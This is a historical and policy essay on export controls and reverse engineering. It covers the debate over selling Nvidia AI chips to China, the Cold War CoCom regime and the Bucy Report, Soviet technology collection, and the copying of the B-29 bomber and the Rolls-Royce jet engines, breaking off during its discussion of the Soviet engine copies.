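# Copying, Reverse Engineering and Substitution of Restricted Technology, and the Case for Selling or Withholding Advanced Hardware

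## What export controls on hardware are meant to achieve

When a rival country wants to buy an advanced machine, the seller's government can permit the sale, forbid it, or permit it on conditions. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before selling listed goods or knowledge abroad. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until the 1840s, the Western allies restricted computers and machine tools during the Cold War, and the United States now restricts the chips that train AI models and the equipment for making them. The decision is difficult because either choice can strengthen the rival. Selling gives it the use of the machine and perhaps some lessons in how to build one, while refusing gives it a good reason to start building its own.

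The sale of AI chips to China is the current example. Since 2022 the United States has required licences for powerful AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the argument concerns the products of the American company Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written in January that China will build that industry in any case, that this will take many years, and that chips sold in the meantime give it a big boost. The Korea Times reports both positions in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia earns money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would train models on the chips.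 They disagree about a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the sale or the refusal. Washington has so far taken a position between the two. It withholds Nvidia's newest chips, but since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell an older one, the H200, case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Financial Express, in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

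### What a rival gains from a sale, and from a refusal

The most obvious gain from buying hardware is being able to use it. A laboratory that buys a supercomputer can run weapons calculations on it in the first week without anyone there understanding how the processor works. A laboratory can also use a machine remotely, without bringing it into the country. In November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences.

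The buyer may also try to copy the product by reverse engineering it, which means taking it apart and testing it to work out how it was designed or made. Engineers can measure the parts of a dismantled jet engine and identify the alloys, but they cannot learn from it how to cast a good turbine blade, which the factory worked out through trial and error. Such knowledge is called know-how, the practical detail of designing and manufacturing a product, and much of it is held by experienced people and never written down.

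Know-how became central to American export control policy in 1976, when a panel under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments reported to the Defense Department. "Technology is not science and it is not products", the panel wrote; it is the specific know-how required to define, design and manufacture a product. The panel also ranked the ways of transferring know-how by how much each teaches the buyer. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review on the lessons of Cold War controls, traces how this reasoning shifted American attention from finished goods, such as computers and heavy trucks, to the ability to produce them. Because civilian and military factories use the same skills, a control on know-how covers far more ordinary trade than a control on particular products.

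Production machinery gives its buyer years of output. A machine tool, for example, makes parts, including parts for other machines. Staff usually come with the machinery to install it, train the operators and make repairs. Governments have begun trying to control these visits separately from the machines. Officials of the second Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop staff of Tokyo Electron and ASML, two makers of chipmaking equipment, from maintaining their companies' machines in Chinese plants.

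The denied country's gains from a refusal arrive more slowly. Customers who would have bought the foreign machine have to buy a local one, however poor, and their money pays for the next version. The state finds it easier to justify subsidies, and suppliers that nobody would otherwise have tried get a first order. All of this encourages substitution, which means replacing a denied product with a domestic or third-country one, not necessarily a copy. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that lost access to American technology in 2019. Its later Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only 5 from elsewhere. This count is a weak measure, since those five may matter most, but the shift towards Chinese components is clear enough.

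Refusing to sell can also hurt the seller. CSIS notes that chip and equipment makers in the United States and allied countries lost substantial revenue when their Chinese sales shrank, and that revenue pays for research. They reportedly also see less of what Chinese competitors are doing. But a rival can get a protected home market even when foreign companies are willing to sell, because its government can tell companies not to buy, as Beijing has done by restricting imports of the H200.

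Export controls can be evaded through diversion, the movement of a legally sold product to a forbidden user or use. Buyers who are refused advanced chips can therefore still obtain some, though fewer and at a higher price. Singapore has charged three men with obtaining servers from Dell and Supermicro under false pretences. Their company reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

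### Delay as the yardstick

The realistic aim of export controls is to preserve lead time, the number of years by which one country is ahead of another in capability. Governments seldom expect to keep a capable rival from a technology forever, and even the most effective controls, in the words of the historian Chris Miller, only "throw sand in the gears".

President Trump reasoned this way in November 2026 about Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips newer than the H200. In an interview quoted by The Straits Times in *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*, he said he would let China buy it in "two years or three years" because by then Nvidia would have something better. He also claimed that Blackwell was about ten years ahead of other chips and hard to copy, according to JawaPos in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026). If both figures are right, the United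 States would sell China the chip seven or eight years before anyone else could make its equal. Blackwell would then be out of date for Nvidia but still far better than anything China could get elsewhere.

The number of years an export control gains or loses depends on what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a country asks in 2000 to buy a large gas turbine for delivery in 2001, and the seller's government refuses. In 2008 the country's own engineers start up a turbine about as good as the one it had asked for. The country has gone without the turbine for seven years. If it wanted turbines for a fleet of warships in those years, the control achieved its purpose, even though people say it failed because the country built the turbine anyway.

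If a firm in a third country had been ready to deliver a similar turbine in 2002, the refusal would have gained only one year. If imports would have taken customers from the home programme and delayed its completion until 2012, the refusal withheld the product for seven years but also brought home production forward by four. Which effect matters more depends on whether the seller is more worried about the buyer's warships in 2003 or its turbine industry in 2012.

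The same caution applies to sales. A buyer that later makes its own version may have learned from the purchase, or may already have been developing one. Assessments of current policy often don't consider what would have happened under a different policy. CSIS, for instance, judges that chip controls "briefly set back" Chinese development and calls them a short-term palliative at best, but it does not estimate how advanced Chinese chipmakers would be today if the sales had continued.

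### CoCom and its record

The longest trial of such a policy was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies ran from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry count seventeen members in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, including the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) that members would withhold from the Soviet bloc. A related body, ChinCom, applied a stricter embargo to China in response to the Korean War. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and only the United States controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and now has forty-two participating states, including Russia. They keep a common control list and exchange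 information about exports, but each decides for itself what to license, and the arrangement names no target. China is not a member. The United States instead controls exports to China through its own rules and separate agreements with small groups of allies.

Nobody knows precisely how much time CoCom gained. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and his estimate does not show how much of the lead would have existed without the controls. Shortly afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats Philip Hanson's study of Soviet technology acquisition as authoritative, and Hanson said only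 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint.

The main competing explanation for the gap is the Soviet economy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that its inability to absorb and spread technology, including the technology it did obtain, was perhaps the most important reason. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom effectively worked, but they too describe Soviet ministries and intelligence services competing with one another for the same Western computers. If the Soviets would have wasted much of what they bought, the embargo caused less of the delay than the gap suggests. Controls on a better organised country could achieve more or less than CoCom did. Such a country would make more of a legal purchase, so a refusal would deny it more, but it would also make more of smuggled goods and find substitutes sooner. Only evidence from the cases can show which effect is larger.

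The cases are also a skewed sample, because successful copies become better known than failed ones. The Soviet Tu-4, copied from the American B-29 bomber, comes up in almost any discussion of the subject, while a design bureau that took a foreign machine apart and failed to reproduce it left at most a file in an archive. Suppose engineers attempt twenty copies and three succeed. If historians write about all three successes and only one of the failures, a reader will find that three copies in four worked, when the true rate was three in twenty.

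This selection problem makes copying look easier than it was, and it also distorts the record of controls. Violations cause scandals, but nobody reports that a weapons programme slipped by three years because it lacked a machine. Undetected smuggling is also missing from the record. CSIS notes that the known chip-smuggling cases were discovered by chance and suspects that they are part of a larger trade. Precedents are therefore better evidence of what was possible than of what was usual.

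### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia design AI chips using specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, which are tiny switches, and the wiring between them. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips, so it sends the resulting data files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's H200 AI chip, as Republic World notes in *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. China's most advanced foundry is SMIC.

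The foundry starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds the circuit on it in layers. For each layer, the foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines then etch material away or deposit more where the pattern requires. This process repeats dozens of times. The finest patterns require EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and are sold only by ASML. A foundry without them can still print fine features on older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and tends to spoil more chips.

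A finished processor is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough. Memory manufacturers supply stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant mounts these beside the processor on a common base, so that the connections between them are very short. Both steps are bottlenecks. ABC News, in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), reports that the supply of memory and advanced packaging has had difficulty keeping pace with demand, and that only a few companies can manufacture these chips. The processor also needs software. Nvidia's CUDA platform lets programmers use a chip's thousands of arithmetic units without managing each one, and AI developers have years of code that relies on it. A competing chip with the same raw speed does less useful work until someone has written equivalent software.

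According to CSIS, the American controls of October 2022 had three aims: to cut China off from high-end chips, to deny it the design tools and equipment for making its own, and to deny Chinese equipment makers the Western components they would need to build that equipment. Foundries also need watching, because Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making some 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI processors. The American rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways foundries and packaging plants can show that an unapproved designer's chip falls outside the strictest controls, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

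Some of these points are much easier to control than others. Factories make chips by the million, and smugglers can hide them easily. Design software can probably cross a border unnoticed. Chipmaking equipment is heavy, is built in small lots, and needs specialists to install and maintain it. CSIS concludes that controls are most likely to work on this equipment. Controlling it also matters more, because a lithography machine keeps producing new chips long after a shipment of finished chips is outdated.

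## How much a buyer learns from products, machines and training

In 1976 the Bucy panel made an early version of the argument for guarding chipmaking equipment more closely than chips, and applied it to jet engines and semiconductors, among other things. The argument appears in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually known as the Bucy Report, from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Besides Bucy, the panel's industry members came from companies such as General Electric, McDonnell Douglas, Perkin-Elmer and Xerox. The government members included the director of the Pentagon's research agency, an assistant secretary of commerce, a CIA official, Maurice Mountain of the Defense Department and Gus Weiss, who worked on international economic policy at the White House.

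The panel's members knew how factories worked, but many also had commercial reasons to want the rules changed. The panel complained that licences for product sales took too long, and that some companies were selling to the Soviet bloc know-how that their competitors regarded as secret. Its main advice, to relax controls on products and tighten them on know-how, would have helped with both problems. The members' commercial interest is hardly enough reason to reject the advice, but it is a reason to check it against evidence.

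Four subcommittees each studied one industry: airframes, jet engines, instruments, and solid-state devices such as transistors and integrated circuits. They found that the difficult part was design and development for jet engines and manufacturing for semiconductors, while the airframe subcommittee spoke of "corporate memory", the experience of a whole organisation. But all four concluded that know-how mattered most, and that a company was unlikely to give it away by accident because somebody had to teach it.

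### Seventeen ways to transfer technology

The panel called a relationship active when the seller communicates often and specifically with the buyer. The buyer's engineers ask a question, try the answer, hit a new problem and ask again, usually for several years, until they can do the work themselves. In a passive relationship, the buyer gets only what the seller already offers the public, such as a brochure or the product itself. The subcommittees graded seventeen channels, ten of which appear here.

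| Rank | Channel | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turnkey plant (a factory delivered complete, with training, ready to run) | High |
| 2 | Licence with extensive teaching | High |
| 3 | Joint venture | High |
| 5 | Training in high-technology areas | High |
| 6 | Processing equipment with know-how | Effective |
| 7 | Engineering documents and technical data | Effective |
| 11 | Processing equipment without know-how | Moderate |
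| 12 | Commercial visits | Moderate |
| 14 | Product sold without maintenance and operating data | Low |
| 17 | Trade exhibits | Low |

The panel admitted that the order was "obviously arbitrary", though the four subcommittees had graded the channels similarly. It based the grades on its members' experience and gave no case histories to support them. It also warned against judging a deal by its name. A licence with extensive teaching ranks second, but one that only gives permission to use a patent ranks thirteenth.

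For teaching to work, the panel said, the buyer also needs a clear goal, money, competent engineers, and suppliers of parts and instruments. These requirements are close to what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, suppliers and organisation a country needs to turn acquired technology into its own production. The panel believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had enough of it in all four industries, a more favourable view than the one in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

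The panel considered only the channels that companies encounter in ordinary business, so the list leaves out espionage, which turned out to be a large omission.

### What the panel wanted to control

Product sales ranked low because the panel thought reverse engineering was "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current design and manufacturing technology. The know-how supplied with a complex product usually dates from its development, so even a buyer who learns all of it learns what the seller knew then. The panel did accept that products and published literature give engineers direction. Engineers who know which approach worked can stop spending money on the others.

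If a buyer learns so little from a finished product, a licensing officer should mainly ask what the buyer can do with it, which the panel called its intrinsic utility. A product whose performance gives it a significant military use needs careful review whatever the buyer says about it, and officials can approve most others quickly. At the time, the Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, 20 to 25 of them for exports to communist countries, and appeared to give a simple sale as much attention as a contract to teach the buyer. The panel accepted that faster approvals would let some useful technology leak, but thought this was worth it to give officials more time to examine the dangerous deals.

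The panel worried more about production machinery, especially keystone equipment, the one specialised machine that completes a production line whose other machines are widely available. A country that already has the rest of the line can use such a machine to start producing in quantity, and may have no other way of doing so, even though it doesn't learn from the machine how to design the product or how the whole manufacturing process works. The panel's typical examples were computer-controlled machines for processing, inspection and testing. An EUV lithography machine fits the definition imperfectly, since much of the other equipment in an advanced chip factory is also specialised, but the same reasoning applies.

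The panel put little trust in buyers' promises about end use, which sellers had to police themselves. For small and medium-sized computers, the seller's representative had to visit only occasionally, if at all. For large ones, the seller might have to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of the machine's use. But a company has little reason to report its own customer, and a buyer can switch a computer from payroll to weapons design without moving it. The panel thought promises worthless for know-how, which nobody can take back, and unreliable for manufacturing equipment.

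The Kama truck plant later gave some support to this view. The Soviets built it over about seven years with more than $1.5 billion of American and West European equipment and technology, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). The plant began producing trucks to military specifications in 1981, and Soviet forces in Afghanistan used large numbers of Kama trucks.

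The panel's remarks on computers fit its ranking less well. It warned that merely having large Western computers gave the Soviets trained programmers and technicians, and experience in managing complex systems. So buyers can learn a good deal about using a machine from a product sale, even if they learn little about making one.

### Evolutionary and revolutionary leads

The panel's goal was to protect lead time, and it thought the method should depend on whether the lead came from evolutionary or revolutionary advances. Evolutionary advances are the small improvements engineers make during ordinary production. A revolutionary advance departs from current practice and takes a country to a level that years of small improvements might not have reached.

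An evolutionary lead shrinks whatever the government does, because the leading country has to work out each improvement unaided, while the follower makes its own improvements and also picks up general knowledge. The panel therefore advised comparing what a buyer would gain immediately from a sale with what it would soon achieve anyway. If the buyer would master a process by itself in five years, a sale today saves it five years, and a sale in four years saves it one. Eventually a sale does so little harm that the government can permit it. By this test, a decision on selling Blackwell to China would depend on how fast China was catching up, whereas President Trump's reasoning rested on how soon Nvidia would have something better.

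When a lead came from a revolutionary advance, the panel wanted to withhold the key elements from both communist and neutral countries and share them only with CoCom members. Secrecy can last longer for such an advance because few people understand it at first, its owners know that it is valuable, and a rival may need experience in an unfamiliar field before it can use what it learns. The panel also wanted the United States to stop giving strategic know-how to any member that let the key elements reach a communist country.

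This rule is hard to apply because officials have to classify an advance while it is still new. The panel itself recognised that many small improvements sold together can amount to a leap for the buyer.

The US government adopted the panel's vocabulary more readily than its priorities. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress defined technology as information and know-how, excluding the goods themselves. The Defense Department kept a list of militarily critical technologies, and its contractor Betac advised on incorporating the list into licence reviews and CoCom negotiations. But *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a National Academies review from the mid-1980s, found little evidence that officials examined the more strategic products more closely than the rest. One American customs officer abroad complained of spending most of the time chasing personal computers.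 The review also noted a lack of well-defined criteria for deciding whether a technology would significantly increase Soviet military capability.

### The Soviet collection system

In 1976 the Bucy panel had no Soviet records to check its claims against. Five years later Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began supplying about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to collect Western technology. Gus Weiss, who had served under Bucy, describes in *The Farewell Dossier* reading them while on President Reagan's staff.

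The Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of the Soviet figures in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). According to the Los Angeles Times article *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*, Pentagon officials refused to say how they had obtained the estimates, but the National Academies panel attributed similar figures to Vetrov's documents. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released the paper with the claim that the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". He was arguing for tighter controls, which is a reason to treat the figures with caution.

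The Soviet Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) ran the collection of Western technology. It brought together the heads of the main defence ministries and oversaw all weapons development. Design bureaus in twelve industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. The VPK turned their requests into a list of "requirements", set priorities and budgets, and assigned the work to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), or other collectors such as the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the East European intelligence services. The ministries evaluated what they received and estimated how much it had saved them. Each year the VPK reported the totals to the Communist Party's Central Committee. One requirement was for an American memory-chip tester made by Fairchild. The Soviets obtained it and copied its design concepts, which saved several hundred man-years of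 work.

Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of hardware, and the Soviets used about half of these to improve military equipment and weapons. They also brought back over 400,000 documents, of which the Soviets used about a fifth. In the late 1970s they were acquiring about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year for copying and reverse engineering, and probably also for direct use on military production lines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense does not say how many went to each purpose, which matters because copying a machine is a very different achievement from running it.

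Accounts of the success rate differ. According to the Pentagon paper, about a third of requirements were met, wholly or partly, each year. Weiss says the KGB's technology collectors met two-thirds to three-quarters of theirs. Both could be right, because collectors who meet a third of the outstanding requirements each year will have met about 70 per cent of the original list after three years. But neither source explains its measure well enough to confirm this.

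In the early 1980s, Western technology benefited about 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. According to the breakdown in the Los Angeles Times, it raised the technical level of 66 per cent of them and shortened or eliminated stages of research in 27 per cent. Another 5 per cent were new projects, and 2 per cent changed direction. So for most projects the recorded benefit was a better product rather than faster development. Projects that did save time saved up to two years if they were at an advanced stage and up to five if they were at an earlier one.

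### The F-18 radar

The most striking saving concerned the radar of the American F-18 fighter. The Soviets estimated that documents about the aircraft had saved their aviation and radar industries some five years of development, and research that would have cost about $55 million in the United States. They used the documents to design new radars that could find and engage targets flying below their own fighters. The borrowed elements included methods of component design, terrain mapping and signal processing. The same material, with documents on the F-14, also prompted work on a new air-to-air missile and helped the Soviets specify equipment for jamming the American radars. The Office of the Secretary of Defense called this one of the most successful exploitations of Western technology ever, so it was not a typical case.

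The F-18 case does not refute the Bucy panel, because the Soviets saved work by using documents, not by taking a radar apart. The panel had ranked engineering documents seventh and products sold without such data fourteenth. An algorithm is also much easier to understand from a written description than from the circuits that run it. Information from scientific conferences, a far more passive source, saved the Soviets about 100 man-years, while the F-18 documents probably saved more than 1,000.

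The radar does show what the panel missed by leaving out espionage. A spy with access to the right files can apparently supply a good part of what a willing seller would teach. Soviet engineers learned a great deal even though no American company was answering their questions. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, spied for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981, and the Pentagon paper credits him too with advancing Soviet technology by about five years.

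### Machines without instructions

The 1976 and 1985 assessments conflict on hardware. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that equipment sales without know-how "do have long-term significance for the Soviets", and that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the related design knowledge. Most VPK requirements for technology seemed to be for hardware only. Copying was a major part of the programme and produced Soviet versions of Western computers and chips.

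Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things as hardware. Much of what the Pentagon paper describes is production and test equipment, including machines that completed Soviet production lines. The Bucy panel had called such machines "keystone equipment" and wanted to control them too. The best evidence for their value comes from a separate Soviet programme that bought equipment in large numbers, through legal and illegal trade, for direct use in factories. It acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of microelectronics manufacturing equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s. The Pentagon paper mainly credits this equipment for the Soviet advances that cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years.

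If that is even roughly right, the Bucy panel ranked processing equipment without know-how too low. A buyer can make good parts with a machine it could never have designed. The CIA had made the same point, saying that grinding machines bought legally from an American firm let the Soviets produce precision bearings sooner than they could have by developing their own.

There are two reasons for caution about the microelectronics figures. First, the traders who diverted Western equipment sometimes installed, tested and serviced it, so some of the machines did come with know-how. Second, the size of the remaining lead is disputed. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. The two estimates may measure different things, perhaps the best chip a laboratory could make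 and ordinary factory output. But with a disagreement this large, it is hard to be confident about how many years the Soviets gained from the machines.

The panel's view is better supported for single samples of finished products. The Pentagon paper considered Soviet basic research adequate and located the weakness in turning an advanced device into something factories could mass-produce. A sample mostly doesn't show how to do that. Most exports also didn't seem worth copying. A 1985 study sponsored by the Defense Department based its estimate of the benefits of controls on 79 cases, out of some 2,000 applications, that experts judged to involve important technology with high potential for reverse engineering. The National Academies panel took this as a sign that most of the benefits came from controlling a narrow range of products. It also doubted the study's estimate of the money denied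 to the Soviets, because nobody had checked whether they could have obtained the goods elsewhere or used them.

### How much time the Soviets saved

The savings in the Pentagon paper are also uncertain because they began as Soviet managers' estimates. A manager who reported a saving of five years had to guess how long the work would have taken without help, and a big number made both him and the collectors look good. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but it still thought the VPK's figures were conservative and noted that they probably left out capital costs.

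Even at face value, the reported savings were smaller than the purchasing budget. The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, while the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or about 2.5 billion over the five years. The VPK may not have spent it all, and the savings figure includes only some of the acquisitions, but the programme did not obviously pay for itself in cheaper research. Presumably the Soviets cared more about getting better weapons.

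Some later acquisitions harmed the Soviets. Weiss writes that in January 1982 he proposed supplying them with doctored versions of the products they were seeking, and that altered computer chips then got into Soviet military equipment. His account is hardly neutral, since the plan was his own and he calls it a great success. Still, counting stolen goods can overstate what the thief gained.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense says the basic time the Soviets took to field an advanced weapon remained about the same despite all this borrowing. The weapons had improved, however, so the years saved in research could still have made a difference. Suppose a design bureau normally needs ten years to field a new radar, and would need fifteen to field one as good as the F-18's. With the American documents, it fields the better radar in ten. Its schedule looks unchanged, but the air force gets a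 radar of that quality five years sooner. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could say how often this happened. The National Academies panel also could not establish how far the difficulty of obtaining Western goods had delayed the deployment of Soviet weapons.

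## Aircraft, engines and missiles copied from bought or captured examples

The Soviet Union copied an American heavy bomber and two British jet engines, each in about two years, and later copied an American missile. The Bucy panel, writing thirty years after the bomber and engines were copied, nevertheless thought that reverse engineering rarely worked. These copying efforts are easier to judge than the savings that Soviet ministries reported in the 1970s, because we know roughly when the copies flew and what Soviet engineers were building before the foreign examples arrived.

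### The B-29 and the Tupolev Tu-4

The B-29 Superfortress cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb. It had pressurised cabins, and its crew aimed the guns by remote control. The Soviet Union asked for 120 as wartime aid, but the Americans ignored the request. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 named *Ramp Tramp*, damaged in a raid on Manchuria, landed at Vladivostok. Three more B-29s followed, one of which crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, but it later secretly let them leave through Iran and kept the aircraft. Walter Boyne, a former director of the US National Air and Space Museum, tells the story in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

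Soviet crews tested the three flyable bombers from January to July 1945. In June Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29 exactly within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept another intact for reference and used *Ramp Tramp* for test flights and crew training. They weighed, measured and photographed every piece and analysed its materials. Among popular accounts, Bayou Renaissance Man's *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014) reports that a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings, and Hackaday's *Stolen Tech The Soviet Superfortress* (2016) reports that the engineers had to remake over 100,000 components.

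The engineers took the order to copy exactly to absurd lengths, reportedly reproducing a repair patch found on the dismantled aircraft. But exact copying kept parts from different factories compatible. Hundreds of factories were working at once, and if one changed a bracket, the factory making the part that bolts onto it had to change that too. Tupolev also had a personal reason to refuse improvements. The police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans, and their chief, Lavrenti Beria, might have taken any deviation for treason.

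Soviet engineers could not copy the B-29's aluminium skin exactly, because it was typically a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick and Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric thicknesses. Using 2-millimetre sheet everywhere would have made the skin about a quarter heavier, while 1.5-millimetre sheet would have weakened it. So the engineers worked out the strength each part needed and chose thicker or thinner sheet accordingly. They also had to accept smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally allowed. The finished aircraft came within one per cent of its target weight.

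Soviet suppliers had to learn to make alloys, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that were new to them. The hardest item to copy was probably the fire-control system, in which General Electric's analogue computers aimed the guns. It needed switches and other intricate parts that no Soviet factory had made before.

The engine was easier because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and had developed their own versions. Tupolev could therefore use the Soviet ASh-73TK in place of the B-29's Wright R-3350. The Soviet engine gave 2,300 horsepower and at first had some of the R-3350's faults, including fires. Tupolev also replaced the American machine guns with 23-millimetre cannon. The Tu-4 was a copy mainly where Soviet industry had nothing comparable.

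The first Tu-4 left the factory in Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. Three appeared at the Moscow air show that August. Western observers hoped they were the three B-29s the Soviets had interned, but a passenger version also flew past, which showed that the Soviets were building their own. By 1950 Soviet regiments had more than 270 Tu-4s, and the factories eventually built about 850, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

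Tupolev was already developing his own strategic bomber, the Samolet 64, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. His bureau shelved it to copy the interned B-29s. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, the Soviet air force had not expected a home-designed heavy bomber to enter service until the early 1950s. Copying the B-29s therefore probably saved two to four years.

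Boyne goes further, arguing that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons for many years. "Many years" seems too strong, because a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb in October 1951, and a Soviet-designed bomber might have been nearly ready by then. The Tu-4 was also a limited threat to the United States, because it could reach most major American targets only on a one-way flight from Arctic airfields that were iced in for half the year.

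His claim that the project modernised the whole Soviet aircraft industry is more convincing. The Samolet 64 had lacked the kind of equipment that Soviet suppliers had to learn to make in order to copy the B-29. A captured aircraft proved that such equipment could be made, and every supplier could check its work against a sample, though suppliers still had to work out how to make it.

### Why Britain sold its jet engines

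In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government asked Britain for some Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent jet engines and the right to manufacture them. A. R. W. Low, a junior minister in the later Conservative government, told the House of Commons that in July 1946 the Labour government had classified the manufacturing rights of all jet engines as secret and refused to sell them (Hansard, 1953). He said it had also withheld an export licence for the engines themselves for several months on security grounds, but gave way to Soviet pressure and granted one that autumn.

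Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* explains why the prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed. Britain had large debts and needed Soviet timber, which the Soviets hinted they might not sell. The Air Ministry wasn't worried, because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, exclaimed "How mad we are!" at one meeting. He thought the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years.

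The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* says that Britain sold the engines on condition that the Soviets not use them for military purposes. If so, the condition did not prevent military use. According to Hansard (1948), when an MP asked in December 1948 why the government had permitted the sale, the minister did not mention this condition. He said only that refusing would have gone against the general export policy of the time.

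Britain almost certainly sold 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. George Strauss, the minister of supply at the time of the later deliveries, gave Parliament those numbers in Hansard (1951). The Nene figure also matches the licences he had described in Hansard (1948), for 10 engines in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947. Some accounts put the number of Nenes at 40. Flight International printed 35 when it reported Low's speech in 1953, but the official record of the speech has 25, so Flight's figure looks like a misprint.

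Britain banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948. By 1953 the two parties were arguing over whether the earlier sale had done harm. George Wigg, a Labour MP, said engineers had assured him that the real secret was know-how, which the Soviets could not get from the engine itself. Low replied that the Soviets had got the engine and made an almost exact copy of it. Wigg's argument was close to the one the Bucy panel made in 1976.

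### From the Nene to the MiG-15

The Soviet delegation that toured seven British aviation and engine companies in December 1946 to choose the engines included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist. Placha Hetman, in *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (2020), says that the Soviet government secretly decided to copy both engines in February 1947, a month before it approved the purchase, and that Soviet intelligence obtained documentation for them. Hetman writes as an enthusiast and some of his dates are doubtful, but if he is right about the documents, Soviet engineers had more than the engines themselves to work from.

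A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The turbine's blades spin fast in gas at about 850 degrees, and under that load most metals slowly stretch, which engineers call creep. Rolls-Royce made its blades from Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy developed to resist creep. The Soviet substitute, KhN 80T, withstood the heat but did not resist creep, so the blades lengthened in use and damaged the turbine. The factories making the Derwent engine also rejected more than 30 per cent of their blade castings.

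The Soviets called their copy of the Derwent the RD-500 and their copy of the Nene the RD-45. Klimov then enlarged the RD-45's combustion chambers and turbine to make the VK-1.

| | Derwent V | RD-500 | Nene I | VK-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust (kilonewtons) | 17.8 | 15.9 | 22.2 | 26.5 |
| Weight (kilograms) | 567 | 581 | 726 | 872 |
| Fuel per hour for each kilonewton of thrust (kilograms) | 104 | 140 | 108 | 109 |

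The RD-500 was worse than the Derwent. It gave about a tenth less thrust, burned a third more fuel per unit of thrust, and seldom lasted the 100 hours it was supposed to run between overhauls. The first engines also took 20,000 hours of work each to build, though the factory had cut this to 4,700 by March 1949.

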